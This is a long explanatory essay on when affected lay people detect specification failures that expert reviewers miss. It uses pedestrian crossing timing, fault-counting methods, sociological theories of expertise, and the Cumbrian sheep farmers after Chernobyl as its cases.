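# When affected lay groups catch specification failures that expert reviewers miss

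## What a specification failure is and how to tell who found it

A specification is the set of written requirements, assumptions, measures and limits that people use to build a system, a trial or a rule, and later to judge it. A specification failure occurs when a system meets its specification in full but still fails the people it affects, because whoever wrote the specification assumed something untrue or chose the wrong thing to measure. Professionals normally look for these failures, but occasionally people with no training who live with the results find them first. The usual example is the Cumbrian sheep farmers who disputed official advice after the Chernobyl fallout. How often this happens, and under what conditions, matters to anyone deciding who should review a medical trial, a planning rule or an AI system, but counting the cases requires first agreeing on what qualifies as one.

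### A crossing that works as designed

At British pedestrian lights, a green figure shows that people may start crossing, and a clearance period follows so that those already on the road can finish. For decades, engineers set the length of that period by assuming that everyone walks at 1.2 metres per second, a speed that dates from the 1950s, according to Pickering's *Time to Cross*. At that speed, crossing a road 7.2 metres wide takes six seconds.

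Suppose a technician mistypes the setting and the crossing gives four seconds. The crossing then doesn't meet its specification, which is an implementation fault, like a software bug. Anyone with the design sheet and a stopwatch can find it.

Now suppose the setting is correct and pedestrians get their six seconds. Western, Withall and colleagues (2025), in *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road?*, analysed the walking speeds of 1,110 people over 65 with limited mobility, timed over four metres at a comfortable pace. The average was 0.77 metres per second, and 17 people reached 1.2. Someone walking at the average speed who steps off the kerb just as the green figure goes out will cover 4.6 metres in the six seconds, with 2.6 metres of road still to go. The controller is working correctly, so replacing it would not help.

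Western and colleagues used data from trials that had recruited people for their frailty, so their numbers do not describe older people in general. They also treat 1.2 metres per second as the speed needed to cross during the green signal, but the assumption applies to the clearance period. Even so, the figure also fits the wider older population badly. Asher, in *Crossing the road in time*, describes a project to test it against the normal walking speeds of older adults in the UK. Western and colleagues report that in that sample of 3,145 people over 65, men averaged 0.9 metres per second and women 0.8, and only 16% of the men and 7% of the women reached 1.2. Some newer crossings have sensors that hold the traffic until the road is clear, which removes much of the danger but leaves the assumed walking speed uncorrected.

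*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues tried to settle their field's vocabulary, says a service can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Unwarranted assumptions can cause the second kind of failure, as can omissions, inconsistencies and typing errors. The paper concedes that failures can be "subjective and disputable", and that people may recognise a failure of this second kind only afterwards, through its consequences. It also has a category for failures that some users experience while others get correct service. A healthy thirty-year-old engineer who tries out the crossing gets across with time to spare, so the test does not reveal the fault.

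### Built right, or the right thing built

Engineers split the checking of a system into verification and validation. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. Validation is "am I building the right product?" and verification is "am I building the product right?" Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a presentation to a systems engineering symposium, pointed out that both questions apply to the written requirements and to the finished product. That gives four checks, and the crossing passes two of them.

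| | The written requirements | The finished crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Are they clear, complete and consistent? Yes: road width divided by 1.2 metres per second. | Does it meet them? Yes: six seconds, every time. |
| Validation | Do they represent the real need? No: many people walk more slowly. | Does it serve its users in ordinary conditions? Not all of them. |

More verification of the finished crossing would not have changed anything in the bottom row. A tester has to compare results with some reference, and Avižienis and colleagues note that for design faults this reference is generally the specification. A test against the specification cannot reveal a wrong assumption in it. More staff, better instruments and stricter procedures help testers find implementation faults but leave the assumption about walking speed unchanged.

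Affected people could take part in validation, and official guidance partly provides for this. Under NASA's guidance on systems engineering, engineers, technicians and operators carry out verification tests in a controlled environment, while validation tests take place under realistic conditions with "typical users". NASA's software handbook extends validation to the requirements themselves, which should meet the expectations of customers and users in both normal and abnormal conditions. But the standard for validation in the systems engineering guidance is what the customer intended, so an organisation can validate a product in good faith without ever meeting the people it fails. For example, the customer for a pedestrian crossing is a highway authority, not the person with a walking frame, who may not be considered a typical user either.

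### Who counts as lay

An affected lay group consists of people who live with a system's results and have no formal qualification in the field that designs or reviews it. An expert reviewer is someone an organisation appoints to check a specification because of their professional training in that field. Both labels depend on the specification, so the same person can be an expert for one and a lay person for another. For example, a cardiologist who walks with a stick is an expert when reviewing trial protocols but a lay user of the crossing outside the hospital.

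A traffic engineer who has had a stroke and now walks at 0.6 metres per second is harder to classify. Strictly, this engineer is not lay. But if the engineer reports that the clearance period is too short, that knowledge came from walking, not from an engineering degree, and a study that classifies the report as "expert" will understate what living with the result contributes. Such knowledge is usually called experience-based expertise, which means skill and understanding gained by doing or living something, without a certificate.

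Campaigning organisations can also combine lay and expert knowledge. Living Streets, the charity that pressed for longer crossing times in Britain, represents pedestrians, but it also employs a policy coordinator, and Pickering's account of its case relies on university research. Its arguments therefore probably did not all come from ordinary pedestrians. It is safer to ask who first made each finding and how they knew it than to rely on the name of the organisation that presented it.

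### What makes a contribution informative

Most studies count lay contributions in some way. For finding specification failures, a contribution is informative if it was new to the reviewers, was true, and would change the requirement.

Each test is harder to apply than it looks. Establishing novelty requires a record of what the reviewers already knew, ideally a list they finalized before the lay group spoke, because almost any point seems familiar once someone has made it. Truth should be judged by someone outside both groups, since experts who missed a problem would be assessing their own work, and the lay group would be assessing its own claim. The last test is whether a reasonable author would change the specification on learning the fact, whatever the actual author did. A remark that the push button is an ugly colour may be new and true but give no reason to change the timing rule.

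Statements of preference need to be treated separately from reports of error. In *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?*, Levinson (2026) tested the effect of giving pedestrians an earlier signal at 95 sites in Sydney, with a target of 30 seconds for the first wait at the kerb. If everyone waits for the signal, the change saves 440 hours of pedestrian time and adds 886 vehicle-hours. At 1.2 people per vehicle, the added vehicle-hours come to 1,063 hours of human waiting, so the change is worthwhile only if an hour at the kerb counts for more than 2.42 hours in a vehicle. Someone could show that Levinson had the hours wrong, but whether a pedestrian's hour should count 2.42 times as much depends on what people value. A resident who says that it should has therefore not found an error in the data.

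Factual gaps and preferences are easy to confuse. *Measuring Pedestrian Delay in Sydney from Signal Data* (Levinson, 2026) contains a purely factual gap that anyone standing at the corner could help to fill. The push button usually records only the first press, so one person and a queue of people produce the same record. Preferences can also become facts about the people who hold them. If the stated aim of a signal plan is to suit older residents, then what they want is evidence about whether the plan meets its aim. Establishing what they want takes a proper sample, though, which two people at a public meeting do not provide.

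Facts and preferences don't settle who is entitled to a hearing. Residents may have a right to speak before a council changes their street, even if they have nothing new to say. That right is a good reason to hold a meeting, whether or not residents find any faults, but it is not a reason to expect that they will.

### Detection, diagnosis and being ignored

Detecting a failure means noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosing it means finding the cause. A woman who is still two metres from the kerb when the traffic starts moving has detected the failure as well as any engineer could. But she might report that the timer is faulty, when it works properly and the walking speed used to set it is wrong. A scorer who marks her report as false counts a correct detection as a mistake, so a fair count has to grade detection and diagnosis separately.

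When experts fail to act on a fault, it also matters whether they had seen it, because the remedies differ. A fault is missed if no expert saw it, and overruled if an expert saw it but nobody in charge acted on it. Lay people can supply information about a missed fault, but with an overruled one they mostly add pressure to fix it.

The walking-speed assumption looks more like the overruled kind, at least in its later years. Researchers had published the study of older people's speeds in 2012, before Living Streets began to campaign in 2014. The charity asked for a speed of 0.8 metres per second, which gives nine seconds to cross the 7.2-metre road. The government's new manual of 2019 allowed engineers to use 1.0, which gives 7.2 seconds. *Pedestrian crossings lights could stay green longer* (Eichler, 2023) reported that Active Travel England, an agency of the Department for Transport, was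 considering 1.0 as the standard figure. Yet Active Travel England's *Critical safety issues for walking, wheeling and cycling* (2025) treats crossing speed as a critical issue only where a person who sets off at the end of the invitation to cross must go faster than 1.2, so a crossing that requires 1.1 passes.

The campaign's central point was true and partly changed the requirement. Researchers on ageing already knew it, but it may have been new to some of the engineers who set signals. Anyone who claims that "the experts missed it" should therefore specify which experts.

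### Counting what each group adds

In an invented example, a city drafts a specification for its pedestrian signals, and expert reviewers find 30 real faults in it. A group of residents then reviews the draft and raises 50 problems. Of these, 20 prove to be real, and 12 of those are already on the experts' list.

The residents' unique yield, the number of real faults they found and the experts missed, is 20 − 12 = 8. Their precision, the share of the problems they raised that were real, is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The two numbers should be read together, because a group could get a high unique yield by objecting to every line, or near-perfect precision by raising only a fault that everyone already knows about.

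Any new set of readers will find some faults, so the residents' eight new ones should be compared with what the city could have got by spending the money on more experts. Suppose a second expert team reviews the same draft and finds 28 real faults, 24 of them already on the first team's list. It adds 4 new faults, half as many as the residents did. If the second team raised 40 problems to find those 28 faults, its precision was 70%, and the city checked 12 false alarms, compared with 30 from the residents. But for each new fault, the city worked through about six of the residents' problems and ten of the experts'. A group's low precision is therefore tolerable when the real faults it finds are new. A full comparison would also account for how serious each fault is and how many people reviewed the draft.

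The overlap between lists carries further information, because it allows an estimate of how many faults exist in all, including those that nobody has found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later makes a second catch. If 60% of the second catch bear marks, then the first catch probably took about 60% of the fish in the lake. Here 12 of the residents' 20 real faults were already "marked" by the first experts. That is 60%, so the experts' 30 faults should be about 60% of the total:

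30 × 20 ÷ 12 = 50.

With the two expert teams, the same sum is

30 × 28 ÷ 24 = 35.

The estimates differ widely. Based on the residents' evidence, 12 of 50 faults remain unfound after both groups have finished. The two expert teams found 34 faults between them, and the estimate based on their results is that only one remains.

The calculation is valid only if the groups search independently, meaning that one group's finding a fault doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. If there are *N* faults in total and the groups have chances *a* and *b* of finding each one, they will find about *Na* and *Nb* faults, with an overlap of about *Nab*. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap then gives *N*. The estimate will be too low if something increases the overlap and too high if something reduces it.

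Two teams of experts with the same training are unlikely to be independent. Suppose the draft has 50 faults, and 15 of them are of a kind that this training never teaches anyone to look for. Both teams are then searching among the other 35. If the first finds 30 of these and the second 28, by chance alone they should share 30 × 28 ÷ 35 = 24, exactly the overlap in the example. The estimate of 35 is an excellent count of the faults that such experts can see, but it omits the 15 in their shared blind spot. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same problem in fault-tolerant computers. They warn of common-mode failures, in which components that were supposed to fail independently fail together, and note that running identical copies of a design gives no protection against a lasting flaw in the design. The remedy they describe is to build the copies separately, to different designs.

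Comparing residents' findings with experts' tends to push the estimate in the opposite direction, too high, because the two groups look for different things. Avižienis and colleagues mention a planned American air traffic control system whose specification at first allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, a very expensive demand that a later contract relaxed to five minutes. An engineer can question that number, which a passenger would have no reason to notice, but may never have reason to notice the walking speed. Suppose the city's draft has 42 faults. Independent searches that found 30 and 20 of them would share about 14. If the residents concentrate on kerbs and waiting times while the experts concentrate on wiring and sight lines, the overlap might fall to 12, which raises the estimate to 50. An overlap of 3 would raise it to 200, and with no overlap it can't be calculated.

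The true number of faults is not necessarily between 35 and 50. We know 35 is too low, because the first experts' 30 faults and the 8 that only residents found make 38, before counting any the second team added. The total could also exceed 50, since there may be faults that neither residents nor experts are placed to see, and glaring faults that everyone spots inflate the overlap between any two groups, which lowers the estimate. The estimate also depends on how a scorer matches the faults. If the scorer decides that one of the 12 matching pairs is really two different faults, the estimate rises from 50 to about 55.

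Unique yield also changes depending on who else has looked. The second expert team's 4 additions may all be among the residents' 8, which would leave only 4 faults that the residents found and no expert did. If the two lists don't overlap, the residents' unique yield remains 8. A study that compares a lay group with only one expert panel cannot show which is the case.

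## Theories of what affected people know that experts do not

The residents in the invented city found eight faults that the first expert team had missed. They may have known things that the engineers didn't, or they may simply have been fresh readers, and we can't tell which from the count alone. Sociologists of science have asked what counts as expertise, and feminist philosophers have asked what people can see from different social positions. Psychologists and economists have studied what happens when people who know different things have to work together. The answers affect whom a city should invite and how it should question them.

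### Expertise without a certificate

By 2002, sociologists had spent decades showing that qualified scientists do not hold all the technical knowledge a public decision needs. This work justified including more people in such decisions but gave no basis for limiting who took part. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, called this the problem of extension and tried to solve it by sorting people according to what they can do.

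Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough knowledge to do the work of a field and add to it, from interactional expertise, which is enough to talk usefully with the people who do the work but not to do it. They drew the distinction from their own experience as sociologists. A sociologist who spends years among physicists may learn to discuss their experiments intelligently without ever being able to run one.

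Neither kind of expertise requires a degree. Collins and Evans credit the Cumbrian sheep farmers with contributory expertise in the ecology of hill sheep, and refuse to call them lay. They also count scientists outside their own specialism as ordinary members of the public. The important distinction is therefore between specialists and non-specialists, and both groups include people with and without credentials.

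Collins and Evans hold that experience is necessary for this kind of expertise but does not guarantee it. Their example is lying in bed in the morning, which many people have done for years without becoming expert, because anyone could do it equally well at the first attempt. The pedestrian crossing is a difficult case for this view, because walking slowly is not a skill either, yet a slow walker knows how far across the road the signal lets her get. Collins and Evans do make an exception for technologies that much of the public uses, such as cars, bicycles and personal computers. They argue that users of these have a form of contributory expertise simply because a design cannot succeed without them. A crossing surely belongs in that group, but if so, a large part of the population counts as specialists, and the category no longer does much to limit who takes part.

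Only one group needs interactional expertise in the other's field for the two to combine their knowledge. The AIDS activists acquired it by learning the language of clinical trials, but scientists can also learn from the affected group. An engineer who is told that "the timer is broken" does this by asking how far the woman had got when the traffic started, and the answer can turn a wrong diagnosis into a useful detection.

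Collins and Evans also treat knowledge and having a stake as separate grounds for taking part. Suppose London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have acquired the owners' right to a say, but the farmers would still have had the knowledge. A survey can establish what stakeholders want, and a solicitor can argue for it on their behalf. But nobody can exercise a skill by proxy, because a skilled person has to respond to whatever comes up.

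Collins and Evans argue that two cases from 1984 called for less public involvement. In July, Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that if this didn't convince people, nothing would. In December, two American agencies deliberately crashed a Boeing 720 to test a fuel that was supposed to make fires less likely. Viewers saw the plane burn, and newspapers called the fuel a failure.

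Specialists interpreted both events differently from the public. The engineers had taken the wheels off the wagon carrying the flask, and there were no rails beyond the point of impact, although wheels or rails could have made the damage worse. In California, a steel pylon had entered one of the engines, making the crash more severe than intended, and some passengers could have escaped the fire. The public had seen what happened but didn't know what a fair test would have looked like. However, these people were spectators who had never lived with either technology. The cases are good evidence that watching a demonstration teaches people little, but they don't show what someone who works beside the railway line might have known.

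### Who chooses the question

The next year, Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, and Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, objected that this scheme starts too late, after somebody has already decided what the technical question is. Wynne was the sociologist who had studied the Cumbrian farmers, and Jasanoff studied science, law and government. Both argued that experts and the bodies that employ them choose which questions to ask as well as answering them. If a government treats nuclear power purely as a matter of safety, reactor engineers are the obvious people to consult. But someone has decided to ask about safety rather than, say, whether the country needs the electricity or who will control the plants. Reactor engineers have no special authority over that decision, and Wynne and Jasanoff held that it should be open to the public.

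Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, restated the point: knowledge can fall short because the evidence is against it or because it has no bearing on what matters in the case. Specification failures closely fit the second description. For example, a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second could be an accurate measurement of healthy adults and still be the wrong number for timing a crossing signal.

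Critics had accused Wynne of romanticising ordinary people. He replied that he had never said the public knows better than scientists, only that publics "know better than you think they do" and know some relevant things better than experts. He considers every citizen qualified to help decide what a public issue is about, which is different from considering every citizen qualified to estimate the chance of a reactor accident.

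Collins and Evans replied to their critics in *King Canute meets the Beach Boys* (2003), and Collins, Evans and Weinel set out the position more precisely in *Expertise revisited II* (2016). The later paper divides the choice of question into political framing and technical formulation. In political framing, citizens should decide through ordinary politics which problems to address and in what order of priority. In technical formulation, experts should decide which fields of knowledge a framed problem calls for. On this view, officials who left sheep farming out of a problem about sheep made a technical mistake, which a better choice of experts would have corrected.

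Collins and colleagues want political and technical questions kept apart because people sometimes present a political aim as a technical finding. Campaigners opposed the sinking of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, and the owners eventually disposed of it on land. According to Collins and colleagues, everyone in the technical debate came to agree that sinking it would have done less ecological harm than disposing of it on land. A person could still oppose the sinking because they wanted to keep the sea pure. Collins and colleagues regard that as a legitimate aim, but no measurement of pollution could support or refute it.

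Separating political from technical questions is useful, but specification failures often occur where the two are hardest to separate. Whether signals should serve people with walking frames is a political question, and how fast those people walk is a technical one. Using a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second answers both at once, and an engineer who copies the figure from a manual may never notice having decided who won't have time to cross. Collins and colleagues admit that neither the public nor the experts can be relied on to identify the right fields of knowledge. They would give the job to specialists in the field together with social scientists who study expertise. Only testing, not the theory, can show whether such a group would have questioned the walking speed.

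The dispute also affects what researchers record. Toxic algae had been appearing in Loweswater, a small lake in the English Lake District with 13 farms around it. For *Understanding Loweswater*, Waterton, Norton and Morris (2006) interviewed farming families and held a workshop to see whether local knowledge could add to what ecologists were learning from water samples. They collected the different accounts without judging which were more valid. This is a sensible way to find out what the problem means to the people around the lake, but it can't give a unique yield without a check on which accounts are right.

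### The standpoint argument

Standpoint theory gives a reason to expect people with less power to notice things that people with more power miss. The political theorist Nancy Hartsock set out a feminist version in 1983, adapting Marx's view that workers can understand a factory in ways its owners cannot. The philosopher Sandra Harding developed this version further. The argument has three premises.

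1. A person's social position affects which facts that person comes across.
2. Coming across facts is not the same as understanding them. People have to reflect on their experience, usually together, before they can see what it has in common and what causes it.
3. Some positions reveal more than others. People with little power have to learn the rules that others make and also live with the results, whereas the people who make the rules can often ignore the results.

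It follows that on some questions, people in less powerful positions who have reflected on their experience will know more than those above them.

A woman with a walking frame who is still in the road when the traffic starts has learned that she cannot cross in the time allowed. The engineer does not know this and has never had to know what it is like, whereas she has always had to know how quickly she must cross. She may conclude only that she is too slow. If she mentions it at a day centre and finds that everyone there has the same trouble at the same crossing, they may begin to suspect the signal.

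Few people would dispute that a person's position affects what they can find out. Requiring reflection is also sensible, because suffering from a system does not automatically lead to understanding it. The main objection is to the claim that some positions reveal more than others. If every view is partial, so is the view of whoever ranks them, and there seems to be no neutral place from which to do the ranking. The philosopher Louise Antony called this the bias paradox in 1993.

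Defenders such as the philosopher Alison Wylie have answered with a more modest claim, that any advantage depends on the subject and has to be shown by results. This works well for a crossing, where anyone can measure who was right. But it gives up any general presumption in favour of the disadvantaged, and it has to allow for the information they lack because of their position. Residents rarely see the accident records or know how one junction's timing affects the next. Affected people also differ from one another. A dropped kerb helps someone in a wheelchair but can remove the edge that a blind person with a cane uses to find the road, so a council that consults only wheelchair users may be told that the design has no faults.

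In *Virtual diversity revisited*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) start from Harding's idea that science becomes more objective when it takes in the perspectives of people it has excluded. They support a more diverse profession on grounds of justice but doubt that it would often improve the science, because the small groups who settle specialist questions could hardly ever mirror the world's population. They prefer "virtual diversity", in which specialists learn enough from outsiders to represent the outsiders' knowledge in expert debate.

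Their critics pointed to Flint, Michigan, where residents complained about their water after the city changed its supply. Marc Edwards, a specialist in lead contamination, took up their case and concluded that river water was leaching lead from the pipes. Shobita Parthasarathy, one of the critics, argued that Edwards focused on lead and so failed to appreciate other problems, including Legionnaires' disease. Collins and colleagues reply that a better translator would have dealt with all the complaints. They may be right, but a translator trained in one field will most easily recognize complaints from that field, and the rest may need to reach the reviewers some other way.

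### Why groups leave knowledge unsaid

Even if affected people know something new, it may not come up in discussion. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three fictional candidates for student president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. When every student read all the information, 83% of groups chose A.

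Stasser and Titus then split the same information among the members of other groups. Each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of its eight good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of its bad ones. The four students together still had all the information and could have pooled it by talking, but only 24% of these groups chose A. In another version, the split led some students to favour B and others C, which should have given them more to argue about. Of those groups, 12% chose A.

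Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Part of the explanation is simple probability. If each person has a chance *p* of mentioning any fact they know, then a fact known to *n* people comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance that a person mentions a fact they know, is 30%, a fact that only one student knows comes up 30% of the time, and a fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time. The gap is wider on a panel of one resident and nine engineers, where a fact that all the engineers know has a 96% chance of coming up and a fact that only the resident knows still has a 30% chance.

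Early preferences make matters worse, because people who already favour an option tend to bring up facts that support it and discount those that don't. People also have a social incentive to repeat what others already know. Gwen Wittenbaum and colleagues found in 1999 that people rate each other as more competent when they exchange information both already have.

The finding has held up well. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups did better when they discussed more of the unshared facts. Whether they talked by computer or face to face made no difference. Stewart and Stasser reported in 1995 that groups mention more unshared information when members know which member has special knowledge of which topic.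 A chair could therefore help by telling the panel what the resident knows about.

These experiments may exaggerate how much a real panel loses. The researchers designed the tasks so that the unshared facts would decide the answer, and in a real review a resident's private knowledge may be trivial or wrong. The experiments are better evidence of how groups handle such knowledge in discussion than of how much of it their members have.

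### Can a varied group beat the best?

In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a result often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". They first ran a simulation in which 2,000 points in a ring each had a random value up to 100. A problem solver was a list of three step sizes between 1 and 12, which makes 1,320 possible solvers. Each solver moved along the ring whenever one of its steps led to a higher value and stopped when none did. The next member of the group then continued from that point. Groups of the ten best individual solvers reached an average value of about 92.6, while groups of ten picked at random reached about 94.5. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

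Hong and Page also proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group of solvers will beat an equally large group made up of the best individuals from a much bigger pool. All the solvers must judge answers on the same scale and never exchange a better answer for a worse one. No solver can find the best answer from every starting point, but whenever an answer could be better, at least one solver must be able to improve it. One solver must be better on average than any other, and the population must supply unlimited copies of each solver.

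For example, suppose a product has four possible designs, W, X, Y and Z, and Z is the best. Ann can get from W or X to Z but can't improve on Y. Ben can get from Y to Z but can't improve on W or X. Ann is the better designer, since she ends at Z from three of the four starting points and Ben from only two. In a very large pool, the ten best designers will all be identical to Ann, so a team of them that starts at Y will stay there, while Ann and Ben together reach Z from any starting point.

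The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem contains little more than this. She found that it needed a further condition to be true, and considered the repaired version trivial because copies of one solver can do no better than that solver, while a big enough random group will include whoever is needed. She also attributed the simulation result to randomness rather than diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity still explains why the random groups succeed, because a random draw tends to produce solvers with different methods. In the same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and others changed the simulation. The values on Hong and Page's ring are random, so a solver that does well on one ring has no particular advantage on the next. On smoother rings, where skill carried over from one problem to another, groups of the best solvers could outperform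 random ones.

Skill does carry over in traffic engineering, so the theorem doesn't justify replacing engineers with randomly chosen residents. It is a better argument against hiring a second team just like the first. Even that argument has a serious limit, because the theorem assumes that every solver uses the same scale, and in a specification failure the scale itself may be wrong.

### Where lay groups should add information

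Together, these theories suggest that affected people will add most when they encounter the result often and directly, in circumstances that reviewers don't share, and when the harm follows soon after its cause. Slow walkers at a crossing meet all of these criteria, but they should add little to a check of its wiring against the design sheet.

Lay reports are likely to mislead when a cause can be identified only by comparing large numbers of people. A parent who sees signs of autism soon after a child's measles, mumps and rubella vaccination has seen something real, but as Collins and colleagues point out, the timing in one child is statistically meaningless. Epidemiologists found no detectable rise in autism in countries that adopted the vaccine. Lay reports are therefore probably more accurate about whether there is a problem than about what caused it.

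The theories disagree about who should be asked. If Collins and Evans are right, people with long experience of a problem should find more faults than randomly chosen citizens, and scientists from unrelated fields should do no better than the public. Followers of Hong and Page would expect anyone with a different way of thinking to help, including an engineer from an unrelated field. A city could test this by giving the same draft for a crossing to slow walkers, random residents and aircraft engineers. If the slow walkers found no more new faults than the aircraft engineers, their experience of using the crossing added nothing beyond a fresh perspective.

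The theories also differ over whether affected people should talk to each other before they are consulted. The standpoint argument predicts that slow walkers who have compared experiences will diagnose more than the same people interviewed one by one. The hidden-profile experiments suggest that discussion will leave out whatever only one of them knows. Both could be true. If so, the best results should come from taking separate statements before anyone meets, and giving one affected person a seat on an expert panel should produce very little.

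Wynne and Jasanoff's objection implies that residents should find the most serious faults if a city consults them before anyone has chosen a measure, by asking what is wrong with crossing the road. If the city instead asks them to comment on a finished draft that assumes a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, they may well spend the meeting discussing where to put the push button.

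## Case histories in which affected people were right

Sociologists who argue that affected people can correct experts tend to cite the same few disputes. Three of the best known involve sheep farmers in Cumbria after the Chernobyl accident, AIDS activists in the United States, and British farmworkers who sprayed the herbicide 2,4,5-T. All three groups were right about something important. They also made claims that proved wrong or were never settled, which people tend to leave out when they retell the stories.

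### The three-week ban

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. In early May, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the passing cloud onto the hills of northern and western Britain. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) reports that on 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, above the limit of 1,000. On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and north Wales for three weeks.

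Three weeks was a reasonable forecast if the grass was clean. A lamb excretes caesium quickly, and the concentration in its body halves about every 12 days. After 21 days, a lamb that started at 1,500 would be down to

1,500 × (1/2)^(21/12) ≈ 446.

Even a lamb at 3,300 would have come in just under the limit.

The scientists expected the grass to be clean because they thought the soil would bind the caesium once rain had washed it in. Clay soils in the lowlands do this, and the research had been done there. The fells are mostly acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile and plant roots can take it up. The lambs excreted caesium as predicted, but they kept taking in more from the new grass. On 24 July the ministry made the ban indefinite, and the last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012.

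The main study of the case does not support a popular version of the story, in which the farmers knew from the start that the contamination would last. Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), which drew on more than 50 interviews with farmers, officials, scientists and others, reports no farmer who identified the soil error or forecast a ban lasting decades. Many farmers followed the advice to wait and lost money as a result. A Welsh farmer whom Nisbet quotes from a BBC interview said that they had been told, "and presumed", that it would all be over in weeks or months.

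Scientists worked out the soil error over the next two years, as the readings stayed high. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known about it and warned the government at the time, but that physicists' ways of thinking dominated the official advisory system. Wynne reports this cautiously, because people can misremember having been right. If the ecologists' account is accurate, officials overruled the ecologists' warning, and they needed to listen to other scientists more than to farmers.

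### What the farmers did foresee

The farmers' best-supported claim was that the valleys had too little grass for the scientists' plan. Scientists advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley pastures until the caesium fell. The advice was sound with regard to caesium. Crout, Beresford and Howard (1991), in *The radioecological consequences for lowland pastures used to fatten upland sheep*, note that Cumbrian farmers already moved lambs to lowland pasture before slaughter, and that the lambs rapidly lost their caesium there. But the lambs normally stayed for about three weeks, and the valleys could not feed whole flocks for longer. One farmer told Wynne that the grass would be "reduced to a desert in days". Another had tried to explain to officials that keeping this year's lambs meant sacrificing next year's as well.

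On 18 August the government introduced a scheme called Mark and Release, which Nisbet describes as a response to overgrazing. Inspectors measured live sheep with a detector and painted any that were over the limit. Farmers could then sell the painted sheep to farms elsewhere, but nobody could slaughter them until they passed a later test. The farmers had told officials something true that the advice had ignored, and the requirement changed, but the farmers gained little from it. Prices for painted sheep collapsed, and many lowland farmers bought them cheaply, waited for the caesium to fall and sold them at a good profit.

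The more famous prediction concerned a test of bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. Scientists spread it on hillside plots at different rates, fenced sheep into the plots, and compared them with sheep on untreated land. According to Wynne, farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given.

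The published results fit this account poorly. In *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs*, Beresford, Lamb and colleagues (1989) tested single and repeated applications of bentonite. Both lowered the caesium in the sheep's tissues. Ewes on the repeatedly treated pasture lost 18% of their body weight and ate 39% less grass, and the summary of results mentions no such loss in any other group. If fencing had been the main cause, ewes on the other fenced plots should have lost weight too. It seems more likely that the ewes disliked eating grass covered in clay. Wynne objected in a note that the paper blamed the bentonite and ignored the possible effect of the fences.

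The farmers may still have been right that hill sheep do badly in enclosures, and that researchers can learn little about sheep on an open fell from a trial in enclosures. But Wynne doesn't date the warning or quote anyone giving it, and the trial did produce usable measurements. The evidence for the prediction about grass is better.

One farmer also noticed that 13 or 14 sheep from a large batch failed the monitoring test, but only three failed when the inspector tested those sheep again. The farmer attributed this to the difficulty of holding a counter against an animal that jumps about. That is a good observation about measurement error, and the retesting also biased the count. Noisy readings cause some sheep to fail and others to pass by mistake. Retesting only the failures can't catch the mistaken passes, so the count can only go down. The bias probably did consumers no harm. Nisbet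 reports that in 1989 inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses from the restricted areas and found none over the limit.

### The suspicion of Sellafield

Many of the farmers Wynne's team interviewed thought the caesium had come from Sellafield, the nuclear reprocessing plant on the Cumbrian coast, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. The restricted area formed a crescent near the plant, and one farmer had seen steam from its cooling towers drift onto the fells where the readings were highest. Farmers also remembered how much the authorities had concealed about the fire, and they cited the excess of childhood leukaemia nearby, whose cause an official inquiry had not determined.

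Government scientists responded by measuring the ratio of two forms of caesium that reactors produce: caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years, and caesium-134, which has a half-life of about two. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained roughly two parts caesium-137 to one part caesium-134, while the ratio in Sellafield's older material was about ten to one. The scientists said that the deposits on the fells had the Chernobyl "fingerprint" and so had not come from Sellafield.

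The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 in a sample can reflect a mixture of sources. If a patch of hillside has 100 units of caesium-137 and 50 of caesium-134 from Chernobyl, plus 100 units of caesium-137 from sources so old that their caesium-134 has decayed away, a sample would show a ratio of 200 to 50, or four to one. Some of that caesium must be recent, but not all of it. Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium had come from Chernobyl and that the rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

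The farmers were therefore right that there had been caesium on the hills before Chernobyl, and right to distrust such a neat answer. But this doesn't show that Sellafield caused the restrictions. Fallout from weapons tests accounts for some of the older half of the caesium, and Wynne gives no separate figure for the fire. The locations of the restricted farms are also evidence against Sellafield as the cause. *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency, lists 335 farms still under restriction that year, 327 of them in north Wales.

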